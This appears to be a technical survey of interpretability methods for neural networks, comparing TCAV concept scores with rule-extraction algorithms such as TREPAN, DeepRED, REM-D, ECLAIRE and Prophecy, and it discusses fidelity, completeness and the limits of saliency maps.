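# Concept-based explanation and rule extraction for neural networks: TCAV, ACE, ConceptSHAP, Küsters et al. and concept bottleneck models compared

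## What concept-based explanation and rule extraction try to explain

Concept-based explanation and rule extraction are two families of methods for making a neural network's predictions understandable to people. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and there are far too many for anyone to learn much by reading them. Concept-based methods describe what the network responds to in terms of properties that people recognise, such as stripes on an animal or bone spurs in an X-ray. Rule extraction produces IF-THEN rules that match the network's answers as often as possible. The best-known concept-based methods output scores, clusters of image patches, vectors or a new kind of network rather than IF-THEN rules, although writers sometimes put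 both families under one heading.

### A classifier in two parts

For a network that names the animal in a photograph, the input *x* is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The list passes through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) explain that a prediction runs from the input layer to the output layer, while training runs the other way and changes the weights to reduce the error.

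For one photograph, the list of numbers that a layer produces is that layer's activation. Methods that work on the inside of a network pick one layer and cut there. In the notation of Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, the classifier becomes

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where *h* turns the photograph into the activation *z* = *h*(*x*) of the chosen layer, and *g* turns that activation into one score per class. The analyst chooses where to cut, and every layer gives a different *h* and *g*. A cut just before the last layer leaves *g* as little more than a weighted sum, while an early cut leaves most of the computation in *g*. Letters vary between papers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use *h* for the upper part of the network, which is *g* in the formula above.

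The class scores are called logits. A logit can be any real number, and a standard last step converts the logits into probabilities. The class with the largest logit is the predicted label.

Suppose the activation had only three entries, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, which rise with the amount of stripes, grass and daylight in the photograph, and suppose the zebra logit were 3*z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The gradient of the logit lists its rate of change with respect to each entry, which here gives (3, 2, 0). Raising the stripes entry by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3, and raising the daylight entry doesn't change it. In a real network *g* is usually not a weighted sum like this one, so the gradient differs from one photograph to the next and predicts the change in the logit well only for small steps.

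A linear classifier multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs yes when the total is above zero. The boundary between yes and no is flat, and the weights form a direction perpendicular to it. An analyst can train such a classifier to distinguish a layer's activations for photographs of striped things from its activations for random photographs. A small classifier trained this way is called a probe, and Kim and colleagues named the perpendicular direction a concept activation vector (CAV).

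A decision tree compares numbers to thresholds one at a time. For example, it might check whether the first number is above 0.6 and, if so, whether the second is below 0.2. Each path from the top of the tree to an answer at the bottom can be read directly as an IF-THEN rule, which is why rule extraction often uses trees.

### Why importance scores for pixels left people dissatisfied

People commonly explain an image classifier with a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each pixel mattered. The basic version is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation in computer vision, describes such maps as practical because most need no change to the trained network and anyone can look at a heatmap.

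Saliency maps explain a prediction in terms of pixels, which mean nothing by themselves. If a map highlights a patch on a bird's head, the network may be responding to beaks or merely to bright areas, and *xAI-CV* points out that the map does not show which. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, call this a problem of the level of abstraction, since people reason by grouping similar examples, while pixel weights describe parts of one image.

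A saliency map also covers only one picture at a time. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", somebody would have to go through the maps one by one and form an impression, with no way to test ears in particular. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) start from the same difficulty of summarising scores for single inputs in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. The problem is worse for time series. In *Conceptual Explanations of Neural Network Prediction for Time Series*, Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues (2020) argue that heatmaps are poor at uncovering global causes, which are rare in images and text but matter a good deal in time series. An overall trend, for example, has no single location that a heatmap could mark.

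The maps may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of the trained network, and other work in which a meaningless shift of the input values changed the maps considerably. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports a theoretical result that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score does not imply that the feature was important. A map can also highlight the right place for a poor reason. Brain lesions usually stand out from the tissue around them, so a map that highlights the lesion may be following visual contrast rather than what is informative for the diagnosis. *Feature salience* (2026) therefore calls for earlier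 successes to be re-examined. People also did poorly when Kim and colleagues asked them to judge from the maps which cue a network used.

Saliency maps are still useful despite these limits, and Barez and colleagues still recommend attribution for triage, debugging and a first audit. An explanation in terms of "stripes", computed over a whole class, uses a concept instead of pixels and applies to more than one picture. It is not necessarily reliable, however, and several concept-based methods use the same kind of gradients as saliency maps, taken at a hidden layer instead of the input.

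### Concepts and rules as alternatives

One alternative keeps the network and explains it in terms of concepts. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns each input a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and intermediate values indicate degrees. Kim and colleagues describe the task as translating between a space of pixel values and activations and a space of concepts people use. They expect the translation to be imperfect, leaving some of the network's workings unexplained and omitting some human concepts.

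The other alternative puts something readable in the network's place. It is not, historically, a reply to saliency maps. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988, followed by a busy decade, a decline and a recent revival. Their sample rule for a network with yes-or-no inputs is

IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₅ THEN class 1.

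For numerical inputs, the conditions are thresholds, such as "x₃ > 0.7". Ciatto and colleagues, who reviewed 132 extraction methods, require the extracted knowledge to reflect the trained network's behaviour with high fidelity. The rules alone must therefore be able to take an input and return a prediction.

Fidelity is how often the extracted model gives the same output as the network it explains. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, compute it like an ordinary accuracy, except that the network's predicted label replaces the true one:

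fidelity = (inputs on which rules and network give the same label) / (all inputs tested).

Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, so it can differ from fidelity, which compares them with the network. If a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs and the rules agree with it on 95, the rules may be right on as few as 85 or as many as 95. A faithful rule set also has to copy the network's mistakes. High fidelity doesn't show how the network computes its outputs, because two models with identical inputs and outputs can carry out radically different computations, as Barez and colleagues stress.

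Rules are also written in terms of the input features. In a table of patients, these are features such as age or tumour size, which a doctor can understand. In a photograph, they are the brightness values of individual pixels, so the first complaint about saliency maps would apply to rules too. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, accordingly list rules as a type of explanation for tabular data and concept attribution as a type for images.

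### Distinctions among the methods

A post-hoc method explains a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network, so that it predicts through something people can read. Kim and colleagues preferred the post-hoc approach because rebuilding a model that already works well takes substantial resources. However, a post-hoc explanation may not match what the network does, a problem that doesn't arise in quite the same form for a built-in explanation.

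In supervised methods, a person names a concept beforehand and supplies examples of it, which limits the analysis to concepts that person thought of. Unsupervised methods avoid this limit by searching the activations for recurring patterns, which a person then tries to name, but they may return patterns that nobody can name. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformer networks, describes the usual steps as recording activations, learning patterns in them, attaching human labels to the patterns, and estimating how much each one contributes to the predictions.

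An explanation can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering a whole class or the whole model. Kim and colleagues warn that local explanations for two inputs of the same class can contradict each other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that a rule set provides both kinds of explanation, since the full set describes the model and the rules that one input satisfies explain its label.

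The last distinction is whether a method reads a network's activations or weights, or needs only its inputs and outputs. In rule extraction, the first kind is called decompositional and the second pedagogical. A pedagogical method can handle any classifier, including one that its owner keeps closed, but it doesn't use the intermediate representations that the network has learned. Decompositional methods do, but their computing time has long limited them to very small networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) attributes this to a search that grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

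### Readable, used, sufficient

Claims about concepts in networks conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether one can read the concept from a layer, whether the prediction depends on it, and whether the concepts found account for the whole prediction.

In the toy network, daylight can be read perfectly from *z*₃, but the zebra logit does not depend on it. A probe for daylight would therefore be very accurate but show nothing about how the network recognises zebras. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a layer encodes a property, but not as evidence that the model uses it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, explain that the probe is trained separately from the network, so it may rely on features that the network never uses for the concept. Low probe accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it does not prove that the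 information is absent.

Dependence calls for a change to something, followed by a look at the output. One such test, amnesic probing, deletes from the activation whatever lies along the probe's direction *w*:

z̃ = z − (z · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then runs *g* on the altered activation z̃. Deleting the daylight direction leaves the toy zebra logit as it was, and deleting the stripes direction takes away 3*z*₁. A drop in performance is evidence of use. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence of non-use, as Barez and colleagues caution, since the network may hold the same information in a second place.

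A gradient check takes less computation and measures how the logit responds to a small step along the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues regard this as a form of perturbation, whereas Barez and colleagues hold that CAVs do not in general provide causal evidence about a concept's role. Both descriptions seem fair, because the gradient does measure how *g* responds to a direction, but that direction may not represent the concept. Suppose the photographs used to define "daylight" mostly show sunny meadows. The trained direction may then give some weight to the grass entry, the logit will respond to it, and an analyst will conclude that the network uses daylight.

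Sufficiency is harder still to establish. Two photographs with equally strong stripes, one with a grass entry of 0.1 and the other of 0.9, differ by 1.6 in the toy zebra logit, so stripes alone cannot account for the prediction, even though they are both readable and used. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar see this as a limitation of testing concepts one at a time, which may find several mildly relevant concepts but miss the main one. Completeness measures sufficiency as the share of the network's accuracy that one can recover from the concept scores alone. It does not show that the network uses every concept in the set. Stripes, grass and daylight together are complete for the toy logit, yet the network never uses daylight. Nor does completeness show that the concepts are meaningful, which Kůr and colleagues leave to separate evaluation. In the rule-extraction literature, completeness instead means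 the share of inputs that at least one rule covers.

### What each method delivers

TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, returns a score for a concept and a class, such as stripes and zebra. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts up images of one class and returns clusters of similar segments, which TCAV can then score. In 2020 Yeh and colleagues proposed learning a set of concept vectors, scoring the set for completeness, and dividing that score among the vectors with a measure called ConceptSHAP. Küsters and colleagues measure how abstract features of a time series affect a model's behaviour, without access to the model's internals. The concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an architecture in which one layer holds a value for each named concept and every prediction passes through that layer.

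Concept-based explanation is associated with rules because Lee and colleagues describe concepts as primitives from which one can build complex rules, and some later methods take concept values as inputs and return logical formulas. Those methods produce the formulas through an added rule-extraction step. Without that step, a TCAV score or a bottleneck layer does not give an analyst an IF-THEN rule.

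## Extracting IF-THEN rules from hidden layers (DeepRED and ECLAIRE)

The usual classification of rule-extraction methods goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle. It includes pedagogical methods, decompositional methods, and eclectic methods, which combine the first two.

### Early methods of each kind

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a pedagogical method called TREPAN. It grows a decision tree that imitates the network. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data near the bottom of a tree, because every split divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN avoids this by making up new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and running the network on them to get labels. Craven and Shavlik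 had it consider at least 1,000 examples before each split. It first expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05 and comes before a node that 40% reach with a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04.

On four datasets, the trees' fidelity ranged from 85.7% for a DNA task to 95.9% for congressional voting records. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the TREPAN tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data. A tree learned from a network can therefore be more accurate than one learned directly from the data, even if the extraction method doesn't use the network's hidden units. But these networks were small, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units.

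LiMin Fu's KT, an early decompositional method, searches, unit by unit, for combinations of inputs that make the unit fire. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and fires when the total exceeds 4. The search returns two rules: IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN the unit fires, and IF x₁ AND x₃ THEN the unit fires. A unit with 20 inputs has over a million possible combinations. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) describes KT's running time as exponential and rules out the method for deep networks.

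In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen give MofN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published in 1993, as an example of the eclectic class. MofN looks for connections with similar weights, so that one condition of the form "at least M of these N inputs are on" can replace a long list of combinations. The boundaries between the classes are loose. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), for example, treats the extraction of such M-of-N rules as decompositional.

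El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed were for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

### DeepRED and REM-D: backwards through the layers

DeepRED (Zilke et al., 2016) extends the earlier method CRED from one hidden layer to any number. It runs the training inputs through the network, records every layer's activations, and then handles one class at a time.

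For a network with two hidden layers, the starting point is a trivial rule: IF the output for class A exceeds 0.5 THEN class A. DeepRED fits a decision tree that predicts whether this condition holds from the activation of the second hidden layer. The tree might give

IF b₂ > 0.5 AND b₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class A,

where b₁ and b₂ are units in that layer. Each of the two conditions now becomes a yes-or-no question of its own, and DeepRED fits one tree per question, this time predicting from the first hidden layer. The conditions in those trees become questions in turn, which further trees answer from the inputs.

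Finally, the algorithm combines the rules by replacing each condition on the second hidden layer with the rules that predict it from the first, then replacing the conditions on the first layer with rules that use only input features. As it does this, it deletes rules that contradict themselves, such as those requiring a feature to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2, and drops redundant conditions.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) keeps this plan in its method, REM-D, but replaces C4.5 with its faster successor, C5.0. REM-D also substitutes the rules for each layer as soon as the trees are ready, so that contradictory rules are removed before it fits trees for the next layer down.

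In both methods, the substitution step can make the number of rules grow exponentially. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and four rules can make each condition true. Substituting every combination turns the original rule into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each replacement has two conditions, the new rules have six conditions each. Another layer with four replacements per condition would then turn each of them into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, or 262,144 in all. In general, *x* rules with *y* conditions each and *z* replacements per condition become *x* · *z*ʸ rules. Many of these contradict themselves and drop out, and C5.0 prunes its trees, so the worst case is rare in practice.

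Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks with various settings and had to abort 65 of 141 runs, mostly because the merging step ran out of memory. On a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and all four needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant pixels.

DeepRED did best on a parity problem, a generalisation of the logical operation XOR, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among eight inputs is odd or even. No single input carries any information about the answer, so C4.5, which chooses one split at a time, had no basis for choosing and never did better than guessing when trained on the network's outputs. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that agreed with the network on all the rest. These 128 rules, with eight conditions each, are correct but hardly comprehensible. Using the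 hidden layers did not help on an artificial task that suits decision trees, where C4.5 trained on the network's outputs gave shorter and more faithful rules than DeepRED.

Shams and colleagues tested REM-D on gene-expression data from 1,980 breast cancer patients, using networks with two hidden layers. When predicting whether tumours had oestrogen receptors, the rules agreed with the network on 92.6% of test patients and were correct for 92.1%, compared with 95.7% for the network. The median rule set had 103 rules with about five conditions each. When distinguishing ductal from lobular tumours, the rules agreed with the network on 88.4% of test patients. This agreement is not very impressive because 91.3% of these patients had ductal tumours, so always answering "ductal" would have been more accurate than either the rules (88.6%) or the network (88.2%).

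### ECLAIRE: replacing whole premises

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid the multiplication. It treats each hidden layer separately and doesn't link one layer to the next.

For a given layer, ECLAIRE pairs each training input's activation with the label that the network predicts, and uses C5.0 to learn rules that predict the label from the activation. A rule might again be IF b₂ > 0.5 AND b₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class A. ECLAIRE then checks whether the whole premise is true for each training input, and learns a second set of rules that predict this from the input features. Each input rule that predicts "true" goes into the final rule set with class A as its conclusion. ECLAIRE repeats this for every rule from every hidden layer. A new input gets its label by a vote among the rules it satisfies, or a default label if it satisfies none.

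The product disappears because a single tree can predict whether all three conditions hold. If that tree yields four rules for "true", four rules replace the premise instead of 64. Rules from different premises add up, so two premises with N₁ and N₂ replacements give N₁ + N₂ rules. The tree for a whole premise may need more branches than a tree for one condition, but its size has a firm limit.

That limit also gives the running time. A tree fitted to *N* examples has at most *N* leaves, so it yields at most *N* rules. ECLAIRE therefore fits no more than *N* + 1 trees per hidden layer: one to get the rules and one for each premise. Fitting a C5.0 tree to *N* examples with *m* features takes time proportional to *N*²*m* at worst. For *d* hidden layers the total is

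O(d · N³ · m).

Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. Shams and colleagues calculate that their REM-D method can build up to 1 + (N − 1) + (N − 1)² + … + (N − 1)ᵈ trees per class, or about a billion with 1,000 examples and three hidden layers.

### How ECLAIRE did in tests

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. One was a synthetic XOR task with ten features, of which only two matter. Two used the breast cancer data to predict receptor status (ER) and tumour type (HIST). Two came from particle physics: MAGIC, with 19,020 examples, and MiniBooNE, with 130,065. The last was to recognise 26 letters from 16 numerical features. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They ran everything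 on a 2016 laptop with a six-hour limit. Their version of DeepRED used C5.0, and a pedagogical baseline trained C5.0 on the inputs and the network's predicted labels. The table gives mean fidelity, with the mean number of rules in brackets.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | C5.0 on network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% (87) | 88.2% (3,337) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53.0% (1) |
| ER | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (1,573) | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) |
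| HIST | 89.4% (30) | 89.4% (71) | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC | 87.4% (396) | 81.1% (3,617) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6% (1,485) | 87.3% (1,183) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.0% (13,144) | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on the older decompositional methods. Its fidelity is at least as high on every task, usually with far fewer rules. The rules are also shorter on five of the six tasks, averaging 3.0 conditions on XOR against 4.5 for REM-D, and 5.4 on Letters against 10.1. ECLAIRE took 4 seconds on XOR, compared with 116 for REM-D and 391 for DeepRED. On MiniBooNE it was barely faster than REM-D, at 2,931 seconds against 2,981, but REM-D finished only because the experimenters had pruned its trees so hard that fidelity suffered.

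REM-D's results also varied widely between folds. On the ER task it averaged 1,573 rules with a standard deviation of 2,936, whereas Shams and colleagues reported a median of 103 for the same task and network design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the substitution step, where a small difference in the tree for one condition multiplies through all the combinations.

ECLAIRE compares less favorably with C5.0 trained on the network's outputs. On the five tasks other than XOR, using the hidden layers raised fidelity by at most two percentage points, and on Letters it lowered fidelity by nearly five. ECLAIRE's rule sets for these tasks were two to ten times as large as the baseline's. On MAGIC it took 58 seconds, compared with less than three for the baseline. The shortfall on Letters was partly due to C5.0 itself. With a different tree learner, CART, both approaches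 reached about 85% fidelity. ECLAIRE rose to 88.8% when it could also use the inputs as one of its layers, but this took 4,800 rules with 12 conditions each.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because for each method the experimenters tried several limits on tree growth and reported the rule set that did best on the test data. ECLAIRE is sensitive to this limit but less sensitive to the amount of training data. On MiniBooNE, using half the training examples halved the running time and reduced fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

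### What rules about inputs reveal about the inside

Decompositional methods seem to promise an account of what happens in the hidden layers, but the finished rules contain only input features. One of REM-D's rules reads

IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN ductal,

where CDH1 and OTUD6B are expression levels of two genes. The hidden activations determined which trees the algorithm fitted and then dropped out.

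High fidelity doesn't show that the extracted rules describe how the network arrives at its answer, since C5.0 had no access to the hidden layers and still came within two points of ECLAIRE on four of the six tasks. Decompositional extraction did succeed on XOR, where the hidden layers supplied a pattern that C5.0 could not find. ECLAIRE's rules for that task rarely include features other than the two that matter, but they also don't show how the network arrives at its answer.

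ECLAIRE's faster approach also loses information about how each layer leads to the next. The intermediate rules in DeepRED and REM-D connect successive layers, so an analyst who kept them would have an approximate route from input to output. ECLAIRE connects each hidden layer directly to the inputs, skipping any layers between. In all three methods, the intermediate rules are hard to read because a condition such as "b₂ > 0.5" is meaningless unless the analyst knows what unit b₂ responds to.

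Rules about inputs can still be useful for tabular data. Biologists had already linked lobular tumours to low expression of CDH1. Nearly 80% of REM-D's rules for lobular tumours that include CDH1 set an upper limit on its expression, and all the rules for ductal tumours that include it set a lower limit. A clinician can check such a pattern against the literature and object if it looks wrong.

The same approach fails for photographs, partly because shifting the picture slightly would move its content to other pixels. Shams and colleagues concede that pixel-level rules may be uninformative and suggest using concepts as conditions instead, as other methods have done. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* finds that extracting rules for a whole deep network looks impractical, but that simple rules explain some single layers well. Rule extraction could therefore be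 one component of a larger explanation.

### Prophecy: rules that keep the hidden units

Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, leaves the hidden units in the rules. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version of a method that dates from 2019. The user chooses a layer and a property of the output, such as "the network predicts 5". Prophecy records the layer's activations for many inputs, either as numbers or just as on and off, and fits a decision tree that predicts whether the property holds. It keeps only the paths on which every training example has the same outcome. Each path is a rule of the form

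IF conditions on the units of layer l THEN property of the output.

Such a rule is a claim about the upper part of the network that software can try to prove. Prophecy passes the rule to Marabou, a program that searches for an input that satisfies the conditions but gets a different label. The search covers a box around the training examples that fit the rule. If Marabou shows that the box contains no such input, the rule holds for every input in the box, but it is not guaranteed outside it. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the box, if necessary to a single example, for which the proof must succeed.

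Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network for handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 was right on every test image it covered and covered 78% of the relevant ones, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule's conditions concern the last layer, which has ten units, apparently one per digit. They require unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and put upper limits on the other nine units, all but one of which are below 2,202.6. The rule is therefore less revealing than these results suggest, because it comes close to stating that the network answers 5 when its score for 5 is the highest.

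A rule for the digit 2 used fifteen on-off conditions on the 32 units of the preceding layer. It covered only 18% of the relevant test images and was correct for 95% of the images that satisfied it. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but had run out of time on the others. In these two examples, the rule that was easy to prove revealed less about the network's hidden computation.

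Gopinath and colleagues also used Prophecy to find rules that predict when CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, classifies cars and trucks correctly. They had 497 images and 263,168 activation values per image. The best rule for correct classification was right on every training image it covered but on only 67% of the test images it covered. The test set appears, from the published percentages, to have contained 100 correctly and 49 wrongly classified images, so predicting "correct" for every image would also have been right 67% of the time. With so many values and so few images, a tree can easily find conditions that fit the training set by chance.

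### Rules for attention in a language model

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a further difficulty because they use components called attention heads to relate words at different positions in a text. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head gives weights to the earlier tokens and mixes in information from those with high weights. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*.

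Friedman and colleagues' rules refer to features instead of single units. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, and a few features add up to roughly the original activation. The rules are meant to predict, from the features in an attention head's input, when a feature in its output is active. The simplest kind, a skip-gram, names two input features in order. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" when "If" occurs earlier in the text.

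To find skip-gram rules, they used the head's weights to calculate how strongly one input feature draws attention to another, and how much the second feature then promotes the output feature. For each output feature, they took the 100 input features that promote it most, paired each with the 100 features that attend to it most strongly, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well, though the fit worsened in later layers.

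Other rules depend on the absence of a word. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws attention away and weakens the activation. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most would probably miss this, since "twitter" does not occur in them. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of such distracting words by inserting them into texts that activated the features, and the activation fell further with each added copy. They found absence rules for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer, along with a few features that depend on how often a word occurs.

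These rules give more information about the inside of the network than ECLAIRE's do, because they come from the weights and describe what one component does. But they cover much less, since each rule set predicts one feature in one head, and nobody has yet combined the sets to explain the model's next word. In the first layer, the conditions translate directly into words, but in later layers they refer to features that themselves need explaining. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it at all. It is unknown how well the rules predict weak or moderate activation.

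## Testing a concept the analyst chooses (Kim et al., TCAV)

Extracted rules either mention only input features or refer to hidden units whose meaning nobody knows. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the analyst starts with a concept, such as "striped", and looks for it in a hidden layer. The analyst defines the concept with example images, so it doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned. The result is a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

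### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, chooses a layer, and runs both sets through the network up to that layer. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, *v*, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

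For each zebra photograph *x*, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activation and multiplies it by the CAV, entry by entry, adding up the products:

S(x) = ∇g_zebra(h(x)) · v.

This sensitivity is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes when the activation takes a tiny step in the direction of the CAV. If it is positive, a slightly more "striped" activation would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this is so:

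TCAV score = (class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (all class inputs).

Suppose the layer has two entries, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and three zebra photographs have the gradients (2, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The sensitivity for the first photograph is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other two are −0.2 and 1.4. Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3. A score near 1 means a small move towards the concept in the layer would raise the class output for nearly every photograph in the class, and a score near 0 means it would lower the output for nearly all of them. A random direction should score about 0.5.

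The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their size. If the −0.2 were −20, the score would still be 2/3, although a step towards stripes would then lower the zebra logit on average. A concept can also score 1 by raising the logit negligibly for every image, so a concept with a higher score isn't necessarily more important. Kim and colleagues chose the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret, and noted that one could use a measure of size instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) averages the sensitivities, which gives 0.53 in the example.

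The score also fails in a layer followed only by a weighted sum. The gradient is then the same for every input, as in the toy zebra network, so all the sensitivities are equal and a single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out such layers for this reason.

### Ruling out chance

Even two random sets of photographs yield a CAV, so TCAV returns a score for a meaningless concept too. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They have two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras,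 but they discarded this result because it failed the test.

With 500 runs, the test detects very small deviations from 0.5. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5, so the concept would pass although its score is nearly neutral. Passing also doesn't show that the concept images were well chosen, because every run usually uses the same ones.

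Later work often replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs, each of which separates one random set from another. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses 20 runs per concept and corrects for testing seven concepts. It also draws new concept images for each run, so the test partly accounts for how much the result depends on the choice of images.

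### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues compute a relative CAV by training the classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other, instead of from random photographs. With more than two concepts, they pool the alternatives, so a relative CAV for stripes separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones.

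A high relative score for stripes means that moving away from dots and meshes and towards stripes would raise the zebra logit. This could happen because stripes raise the logit or because dots lower it. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, so those scores do not measure a concept by itself.

### Tests on image classifiers

When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another image classifier, many of the results were as expected. The colour red mattered for fire engines, and stripes mattered for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. Such findings can help someone looking for bias, but they don't show that the method works, because nobody knows independently what these networks rely on.

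Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate the right answer. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct class name. To find out which cue each network had learned, they tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on the caption should do badly. They trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

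For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were also higher for the picture. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score tracks what a network uses. But the test covers only four networks and two very different cues. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that can recognise a cab without its caption may still use the caption when there is one.

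In a study of saliency maps, 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the same networks. Each person did six tasks about one network, which had been trained with captions that were either always right or always random. In each task, they looked at four images with their saliency maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which of the two cues was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The study used two types of map, and whenever one led people to the correct cue, the other did not.

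Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, which identified the correct cue. The study shows that people misread two kinds of saliency map on this task, but the participants never saw TCAV scores, so we don't know how well they would have understood them.

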